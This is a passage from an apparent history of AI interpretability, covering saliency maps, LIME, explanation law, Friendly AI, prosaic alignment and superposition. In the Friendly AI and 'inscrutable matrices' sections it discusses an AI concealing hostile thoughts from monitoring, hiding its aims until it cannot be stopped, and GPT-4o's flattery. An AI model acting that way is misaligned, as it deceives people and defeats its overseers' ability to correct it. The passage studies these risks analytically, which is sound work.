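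In an essay for The Conversation, the sociologist David Beer goes further and claims that neural network researchers have pursued the unexplainable from the start and have taken opacity as a sign that a system is advanced. He relies on interviews with the field's pioneers. Jack Cowan recalled visiting Wilfred Taylor's learning machine in London in 1956 and finding that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on". David Rumelhart remembered hours of tinkering with early models in the 1970s: "We didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work".

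These recollections are good evidence that the pioneers didn't understand their machines, but they give little reason to think anyone liked it that way. Cowan wondered whether there was "something fishy" about Taylor's machine, and Rumelhart sounds frustrated. In 1986, once Rumelhart and Hinton had networks that worked, both made an effort to find out what the hidden units did.

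## Saliency maps and the promise of explanations after the fact

After deep networks took over image recognition, some researchers looked for a way to explain the networks' decisions without changing the networks. They turned to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a decision after the model has made it. Unlike the pneumonia team, they wouldn't have to give up accuracy. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program translated the rules it was actually using. But a separate method may describe something other than how the model reached its decision, so somebody has to check its account.

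### Turning a gradient into a picture

A saliency map is a version of the input image that is bright where the pixels supposedly mattered most to the model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived the simplest kind from a model that anyone can read. Suppose a program scores how much an image looks like a dog by adding up weighted pixel values:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

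Each x is the brightness of a pixel, and a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters more than one with a small weight. A deep network's score is a much more complicated function of the pixels. Close to any one image, though, a weighted sum approximates it, just as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The weights in that sum are the gradient:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The weight of pixel i is the rate at which the dog score changes when that pixel changes and the others stay the same. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, its weight is 3. The saliency map shows the size of each weight and ignores its sign. In a color image every pixel has three weights, and the map uses the largest. Backpropagation can calculate all the weights in a single pass by working back from the score to the pixels.

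The maps can locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford used them to do this in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with a network trained only on image labels, not on the objects' positions. Their error rate was 46.4 percent. The winner, which had trained on positions, had an error rate of 29.9 percent. The Oxford team's 2012 entry had also trained on positions but did worse than their 2013 entry, with an error rate of 50 percent.

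But a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. The pixels it highlights are the ones an attacker would alter to make an adversarial example, and they may not be the reason for the label. Suppose a dog score equals the amount of fur in a picture up to 1, and then stays at 1. In a picture where the amount is 3, a little more or less fur makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the map is dark, even though the score would be zero without the fur. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as the amount rises from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies that average by 3, so the fur gets credit for the whole score of 1.

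### LIME's local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works on any classifier. Like TREPAN in the 1990s, it needs only the model's outputs. TREPAN fitted one tree to a whole network, whereas LIME fits a short weighted sum to the model's behavior around a single input. For a text, it deletes words at random, runs the model on what remains, and looks for the weighted sum g that minimizes

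Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is one of the shortened texts, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is a number that gives more influence to texts closer to the original. LIME also limits how many words g may use.

Take an invented classifier that estimates the probability that a review is positive, and a review that consists of the words "not bad".

| Words kept | Classifier's output | Influence (π) | LIME's approximation |
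|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| not | 0.3 | ½ | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.1 | ½ | 0.3 |
| (none) | 0.5 | ¼ | 0.1 |

The best fit is 0.1, plus 0.4 if "not" is present, plus 0.2 if "bad" is present. LIME would show that both words made the review look positive and that "not" counted twice as much. That describes this review fairly, but it would be badly wrong about a review that just said "bad". The explanation also depends on what counts as close. If all four texts had equal influence, the contributions would be 0.25 and 0.05, and "bad" would hardly seem to matter. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook such sources of uncertainty in LIME. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with a simpler one also applies, since the approximation doesn't match the classifier's output on any of the four texts.

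Even so, LIME found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. After the researchers removed many such words, the classifier's accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the original test but rose from 57.3 to 69 percent on a new collection of web pages. People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier after seeing LIME's explanations for a few posts, though most could also do so with a cruder method of explanation.

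In another experiment, the researchers deliberately gave a classifier the kind of fault described in the tank story. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they were looking at the pictures a second time.

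### Maps of a network that knows nothing

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods to choose from, and they often judged them by whether the maps looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and made the maps again. Everything the network had learned was in its weights, so a map that explained what it had learned should have changed.

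On a large ImageNet network they did this in 17 stages, from the output back toward the pixels. In a second test they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
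| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation's picture of a bird stayed nearly the same after all the network's weights had become random. With the two mixed methods, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but people could still make out the bird. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape shows up whatever the network has learned.

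Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, an old image processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Most of the edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird, so a person who sees them highlighted may conclude that the network based its output on the bird, even though the map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing.

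Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that failed the test can't support any task that needs an explanation faithful to the model, such as finding its faults. Passing the test rules out only one way of being unfaithful, because a map can change along with the weights and still be wrong about what caused the output.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the images. Its experiments used networks trained to label pictures of more than one object by just one of the objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained networks differed from those for a random network, so it passed. This is a reason to doubt that the method always ignores the model. It doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph because, as the paper points out, nobody generally knows what the correct map is. Researchers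 still use the 2018 test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier whose maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that.

### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success of saliency maps involves pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a deep network. The other, like the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest, used Fisher vectors, an older technique built on features designed by people. Both were very good at recognizing horses.

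The researchers made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" became much lower, while the deep network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier labeled the car a horse.

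The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Investigators exposed him by changing what he could see, and the Ferrari test works the same way. It would be convincing even if the map had been a lucky guess. That matters because Adebayo and colleagues note that in a common type of network, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input, which had mixed results in their test. Researchers can use a map to form suspicions about a model even if the map isn't reliable enough to confirm or rule them out.

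Researchers also missed problems when they looked at maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the deep network's maps for all 20 kinds of object and found nothing wrong. They then had a computer sort the maps into groups, and one group of airplane pictures stood out. To make the pictures square, they had padded the edges, and in airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

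### Several aims with one name

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, usually without defining it. Some wanted to be able to trust a model. Others wanted clues about causes, assurance that the model would work in new conditions, useful information for a person making a decision, or a way to check that decisions were fair. He thought these aims all reflected a gap between a model's test score and what people needed from it.

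An explanation can serve one aim and fail at another. If trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no explanation. Accuracy isn't enough for fairness, because a model can predict arrests well by reproducing the bias of the police. Lipton also doubted that simple models are always easier to interpret than deep networks, since a weighted sum with thousands of elaborate features is too big for anyone to follow. Even a short sum can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

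He accepted that post hoc explanations can be informative, but he warned that designing them to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but false. He compared this to college admissions, where officials attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason may be race or gender.

The US defense agency DARPA took on most of these aims at once. Its Explainable AI program began in 2017, with eleven teams developing new methods and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed users' questions, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" A saliency map helps answer the first of these at most. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the goal was for users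 to understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. That sometimes means trusting them less, as it did for the students who saw the snow.

The program's teams ran studies with about 12,700 people, most of whom took part unsupervised. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, though the effort of interpreting them could also make people do worse.

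The preference is weak evidence that explanations are useful. Doctors had expressed the same preference in the MYCIN survey, but no hospital adopted MYCIN. Another of the program's studies ran the kind of test Michie had wanted and measured something closer to understanding. Radiologists saw example scans, chosen by a method for explaining how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

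When the program ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because a developer, a doctor and a patient need different explanations. They thought that measuring whether an explanation is effective still needed a lot of work. The psychology team's plan to build a computational model of how people understand explanations had proved too ambitious. The program had started by assuming a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, but its managers came to think that explanation could sometimes improve accuracy. One method that compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence used in training raised accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3 to 85 percent. The managers, who were judging their own program, claimed only to have laid a foundation.

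### Secret formulas and the right to an explanation

Meanwhile, lawmakers and courts were dealing with people who wanted to know why a computer had decided against them. Sometimes the only obstacle was secrecy. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who objected that he could not examine how the score was calculated because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016.

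Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can tell whether it is opaque in the way a deep network is, though people often call it a black box. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. If COMPAS resembles that formula, publishing how it works would let any statistician explain a score.

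The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman described this in 2016 as a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation contained no such right. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble, and they read the binding articles as requiring only a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Lipton had asked how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

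The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely settled the legal question on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them in particular had been made. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under that procedure, secrecy alone would not have ended a case like Loomis's.

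The judges suggested that a firm might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A firm can do this without understanding its model, by running it again with, say, a higher income, and the answer would still be true and useful to the customer. Describing the principles actually applied is harder, and a firm that uses a deep network may not know them. The Austrian case was partly about trade secrets, so it doesn't settle what a court would accept from a firm that was willing to disclose everything but couldn't explain the result.

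The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Article 86 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*) applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and seriously affects a person. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Under this wording, an employer might comply by explaining how much weight it gave to a program's ranking of job applicants, without explaining how the program ranked them.

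It is unclear when people can start using this right. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, days before most of the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on August 2 as planned, but that the amendment postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to apply already. But those sections contain the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until they apply, and that Article 86 therefore does not yet cover any.

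## Friendly AI and the plan to design an inspectable mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to understand an AI before it was built, whereas people who make saliency maps try to find out what a finished system did. He had helped found the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expected an AI able to rewrite its own code to pass human ability and become vastly more intelligent within weeks or even hours. Nobody would then have time to study and repair it, so its builders had to understand its goals in advance.

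### Goals that come with their reasons

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called an AI Friendly if its actions benefit people and don't harm them. Friendliness would be the AI's only ultimate goal, and it would value anything else only as a means to that goal. For example, it would value curiosity if it predicted that curiosity leads to discoveries and that discoveries help people. If it later learned that curiosity doesn't lead to discoveries, curiosity would lose that value without anyone having to edit a list of goals.

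A young AI would know too little to make such predictions, so its programmers would supply them. Yudkowsky worked through an example with made-up numbers. The AI starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. If it does, the programmers will say so 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, they will say so by mistake 0.01 percent of the time. When the AI hears them say it, the probability becomes

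(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.999.

One sentence is enough to settle the matter only because the AI expects the programmers to make that mistake very rarely. If a fifth of the statements they called 99 percent certain turned out to be false, the AI would learn to treat "99 percent" as 80 percent.

The programmers therefore had to be honest with the AI and understand their own motives. If they wanted it to spend most of its time improving itself, they could make self-improvement a second ultimate goal, but then the AI would pursue it whether or not it helped anyone. Yudkowsky told them to work out why they wanted the improvement and to give the AI that reason. He wanted the AI to have a reason for every goal, unlike MYCIN, which had been given its tetracycline rule without the reason behind it.

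Yudkowsky also expected programmers to make mistakes about Friendliness. An AI that treats its three goals as correct by definition will resist if someone tries to delete one, because it will predict that its future self would pursue only the other two. Yudkowsky's AI would instead treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. A correction from the programmers would then be evidence about what Friendliness is, so the AI would have a reason to accept it.

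### A machine that reads itself

The AI would have full access to its own source code. It could replay a module's execution in slow motion and trace its thoughts back to their causes. Because it could also rewrite itself, a safeguard would last only if the AI agreed with the reason for it. Yudkowsky thought external restraints were hopeless: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

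Yudkowsky still wanted people to be able to check on the AI. It would follow a rule never to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers, and would understand that they could correct only the faults they could see. He described a "flight recorder", which would store every input to a fully predictable computer so that people could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment. An AI that hid a plan would then have to defeat every tool that people might later invent for reading the old states. Yudkowsky doubted that his institute could afford a flight recorder. In a cheaper version, the AI would write readable summaries of its thoughts to storage it couldn't alter. This would work only if an intention to deceive appeared in the summaries before the AI acted on it.

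These checks were a backup. In a table of assumptions for safe design, Yudkowsky told engineers to assume that the AI's thoughts would be opaque and that it could probably hide hostile ones. People needed to understand how the goals fit together, and the AI would do most of the detailed inspection.

Nobody built such a machine, so the plan was never tested. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory of intelligence behind it was neither classical AI nor neural networks, but he had no working system based on that theory. Self-inspection also required code that an intelligent reader could follow, whereas a language model given a copy of its own weights gets the same file of numbers that its developers already have.

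One of his predictions looks better. He argued that faster computers make it easier to build an AI but not a Friendly one, which takes "depth of understanding". With enough computing power, he thought, people could produce an intelligence they didn't understand through methods such as simulated evolution, which he considered unsafe. After 2012, deep learning, though a different method from evolution, let developers use computing power in place of a theory of how the result would work.

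### A rejected mortgage and a chess computer

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky raised the same concern about more ordinary software in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They imagined a bank that uses a learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program never sees an applicant's race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

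If the program is a complicated neural network, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in very poor areas. They concluded that programs with social roles should be "transparent to inspection".

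The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Shapiro's chess work had shown that a decision tree can be correct and still make no sense to an expert. An auditor could also test a neural network by changing the addresses, but would first have to suspect that they mattered, as with the pneumonia network. In a short tree, even someone who wasn't looking for the address question would see it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to verify what a general AI, a machine that can act in many fields, was trying to do. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers played worse than Kasparov and couldn't predict its moves, but they were justifiably confident that the moves would lead toward winning positions. People might similarly inspect a general AI's design and confirm that it was searching for ethical solutions, without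 knowing which ones it would find.

Knowing a machine's aim seems more achievable than predicting its behavior. But Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the search themselves. The developers of a trained network write only the measure of success used in training. The network may do well on that measure while pursuing something else, and people don't know how to find its aim by inspecting it.

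### Doubts about logic

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, examined the case for readable methods in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). He began with what he called a common view, that testing gives some confidence in a system, but seeing how it works gives people more ways to verify it. On this view, logic-based programs are usually more transparent than statistical ones, though less widely used, so people who care about safety should invest heavily in transparent methods and in making opaque ones clearer.

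Another way is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Engineers had used it on flight controls and pacemakers. In an online discussion of the essay, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one participant gave an example of what testing can miss. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, takes roughly n × log₂ n steps for most lists of n items, or about 10,000 steps for 1,000 items. A tester who tries it on 1,000 random lists will probably never see anything worse. But an attacker who studies the program can construct a list that takes about n² steps, or a million, and bring the system to a halt. Someone else replied that competent testers wouldn't use only random lists.

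Proof has limits too, since it covers only the hazards somebody thought to specify and takes so much work that engineers usually reserve it for critical parts. In one project often cited as a major use of formal methods, engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

Muehlhauser then questioned whether logic stays transparent as a system grows. A program of 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure the same would be true with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the network for the probability of a statement, and they may have no way to get this from the rules. A participant in the discussion objected that this works only if the network has a node for exactly that statement and people know which one it is. Muehlhauser conceded a similar point in a footnote, that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no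 human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from its method and how much from the tools people use to inspect it. The old expert systems support both doubts. Digital's engineers could read each of XCON's rules but couldn't foresee their combined effect. MYCIN's rules were easier to follow through the WHY and HOW commands than in a printout.

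Another participant asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough. His essay gave no evidence that it could, and neural networks were by then winning image recognition contests.

### Planning without a theory of intelligence

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who soon afterward joined OpenAI, proposed that researchers plan for what he called prosaic AI. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains the assumption behind this work, which is that people will reach general AI by scaling up techniques they already have, without discovering "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend.)

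Christiano thought this was plausible enough to prepare for, but didn't claim it would happen. He thought nobody would know how to align such an AI, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. He rejected the excuse that researchers couldn't do useful work until they knew what advanced AI would look like, because if it was going to be prosaic, they might already have the methods to experiment on.

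Researchers who accepted this gave up Yudkowsky's plan to understand a mind before building it. They also stopped counting on progress in AI to supply that understanding along the way. Instead, they looked for training procedures that would produce good behavior in a system nobody fully understood. In some proposals, a network learns from people's preferences or imitates what people do. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

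Christiano himself proposed amplification, which builds stronger systems out of ones weak enough to trust. Suppose a model can reliably check one page of a contract. Twenty copies can check a twenty-page contract, and another copy can combine their findings. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer by itself and use copies of the new model on a harder task.

Yudkowsky criticized this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He didn't see how a collection of limited agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of an advanced AI "that they don't understand". Christiano replied that the safety of the whole didn't simply follow from the safety of the parts. He wanted to start with weak agents that weren't internally pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that introduced no harmful aims,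 and repeat.

This can work without anyone understanding the finished system, but every round has to be safe. If each round had a 1 percent chance of introducing a harmful aim, the chance that at least one of 20 rounds would do so is about 18 percent. Checking a particular round would again require looking inside a trained network.

Christiano recognized that people could be uncomfortable relying on AI they don't understand. In a 2018 interview, he imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens. If they reject every proposal whose argument they can't follow, they permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

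MIRI was also adapting to learning systems. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) surveyed eight areas of research on how to keep such systems in line with their operators' interests. They concentrated on choosing the right objective and on preventing harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

### Inscrutable matrices

By 2022 Yudkowsky expected these efforts to fail. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for thinking that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A central one is that nobody knows what is going on inside the "inscrutable matrices", the huge tables of numbers that make up a modern network.

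Yudkowsky wrote that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. He feared that nobody would find the solutions in time, even if they were as simple as an improvement to neural networks that took decades to catch on. Early networks mostly used sigmoid units, which squeeze their output into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than ¼, so, leaving the weights aside, ten layers of them shrink the signal used in backpropagation to less than a millionth of its size. A newer kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active.

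His conclusion therefore depends on both opacity and the lack of a second chance. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery without looking inside the model, because people noticed the behavior and it did limited damage. Correcting behavior after people notice it won't work against a system capable enough to hide its aims until it can't be stopped. But the unreadability of the matrices doesn't determine whether such a system will appear before people have learned from lesser failures.

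In 2023 a blogger replied that giant matrices might be the best anyone could hope for. The blogger argued that any system with flexible, general intelligence will probably be some sort of large network, so artificial networks should be compared with other networks, such as brains, rather than with a tidy program that nobody knows how to write. Researchers can record every number in an artificial network, run it again on the same input and change a single weight to see what happens, none of which neuroscientists can do with a living brain.

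Someone who had studied the brain for years disagreed. Brains have parts that do much the same job in the same place in everyone, and adults can do little to rearrange them, so a person with electrodes in the brain probably couldn't hide fear by moving it to another region. In an artificial network, a function can turn up anywhere or be spread over many places, and it can move when developers retrain the network. The roles of NETtalk's units had varied this way between training runs, but its overall patterns of activity had stayed much the same, so the lack of fixed locations makes a network harder to read but not unreadable.

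The blogger's argument about access is convincing. Developers routinely save copies of a network as it trains, which gives them much of what Yudkowsky's impractical flight recorder would have provided. But having these copies doesn't mean that people can understand them, or will learn to soon enough. And since nobody has built an equally capable system by other means, nobody can compare how well people understand the two kinds of system.

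### A mess or a missing concept

A more recent argument is that a network looks like a mess partly because the reader doesn't know the natural ways the world divides up. On this view, a well-trained network's knowledge follows those divisions. Minsky's expression with six pairs of conditions is a small example, since it looks cluttered until the reader thinks of counting.

People who accept this argument are skeptical that choosing a form in advance will make networks readable. They compare it to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the form is wrong, the designer ends up with another network that is hard to read, and learns that the guess failed but not what to try next. Random forests, for example, are hard to interpret even though they consist of readable trees.

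A synthetic biologist trained a small network on bacterial DNA, hoping to find one unit for each of two known patterns, both symmetrical and 22 letters long. He instead found groups of units, each active at a single position in the pattern. The network represented the patterns well, but not in the form he had guessed. He spotted the arrangement most easily by plotting how similar the network's activity was at different positions.

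The argument's weakness is that whenever people can't understand a network, its defenders can say those people lack the right concepts. To test it, someone has to name the missing concepts and show that people can use them to predict how the network will respond to new inputs, or to change its behavior as intended.

Researchers have also had some success with the guesswork dismissed in the argument. One group trained networks in which most of the connections were zero, on the crude assumption that only a few concepts interact at a time, and found that some computations became much easier to follow. A skeptic estimated that the method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same ability. A member of the group thought that estimate too pessimistic but doubted the method would ever match the efficiency of ordinary training.

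## The car neuron and the reverse-engineering of neural networks

Researchers who had given up on designing a mind they could understand could still try to understand a trained one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and computations that people can understand, as a programmer might recover a program's logic from its compiled code. Much of the early work was on InceptionV1, a network with about 7 million weights that Google entered in the 2014 ImageNet contest. Its hidden units for recognizing cars became standard evidence, first that people could read a network and later that networks were too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped make both arguments withdrew the second one.

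### Windows above wheels

In 2020 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, both then at OpenAI, and four colleagues claimed that people could understand individual neurons and the weights connecting them. They used "circuit" to mean a set of connected neurons that performs an identifiable computation.

In one of their circuits, a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responded to cars. Important inputs to it came from three neurons in the previous layer that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. Because the network slides each pattern of weights across the image, every connection is a small grid with one weight for each position. The weights from the window neuron were positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel neuron were the other way around. So the car neuron became active when there were windows above wheels.

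This was better evidence than a set of pictures with something in common, since Szegedy's team had shown that even a random mixture of neurons can produce such a set. Here the pictures suggested that the neuron detected cars, and the weights provided independent evidence that it did. Someone who had seen only the weights could predict that the neuron would respond less to an upside-down car. Cammarata and his colleagues later went further in their study of neurons that detect curves. They set the weights of some curve detectors by hand, and these neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

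The researchers often used feature visualization to find out what a neuron responded to. A computer starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activity, which produces a dreamlike picture of, say, wheels and windows. The method uses the same gradient as a saliency map, but applies it hundreds of times.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Other neurons in InceptionV1 made less sense. Neuron 55 in a late layer, 4e, responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description quoted in the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The neuron was polysemantic, like many of NETtalk's hidden units. In the layer after the car neuron, the network seemed to spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, instead of having another neuron for cars.

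Olah and his colleagues explained this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network overlaps concepts so that it can store more of them than it has neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and the world contains many more. Researchers at Anthropic, which Olah helped found, developed the idea in 2022 using tiny networks. In a passage quoted in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, they wrote that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron matched one feature, such as the color red or a dog's snout.

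Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

car = (0.5, 0.87), cat = (0.5, −0.87), dog = (−1, 0)

The first number is the activity of A and the second is the activity of B. If a picture contains more than one of these things, their numbers are added together. To recover a concept, a later layer multiplies the activities of A and B by that concept's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the picture contains only a car, the total for "car" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, and the total for "cat" is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, which becomes 0.

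| Picture contains | Neuron A | Neuron B | Car | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and cat | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can therefore handle three concepts perfectly if only one appears at a time. When two concepts appear together, their signals are weaker, and when all three appear, the network can't distinguish the picture from an empty one. So superposition works well for concepts that rarely occur together. A network with hundreds of neurons can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with only slight interference, because it has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

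Neuron A responds equally to cars and cats, although they are unrelated. The network could just as well have paired cars with dogs. If real networks work like this, knowing what activates a neuron tells people little about how the network organizes concepts, and they have to separate the overlapping concepts before they can interpret the network.

But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, the network has as many neurons as concepts, but the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons. With car as (0.71, 0.71) and cat as (0.71, −0.71), neuron A again responds to both, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere. This is a distributed representation, like those in NETtalk.

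### Sparse autoencoders

To undo the overlap, researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to re-express a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. It takes the activity of a layer, *a*, calculates a strength *f* for each feature, and then tries to rebuild the activity from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the two sets of weights to minimize

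‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second part is the total strength of the features, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Increasing λ makes the list of active features short enough for people to read, but loses more of what the model was computing.

Given enough pictures of cars, cats and dogs, an autoencoder with three features could find the three directions in the example and output 1 for "car" when the neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0.87. But the penalty also lowers the output. For a car at full strength, the sum to minimize is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 instead of 1.

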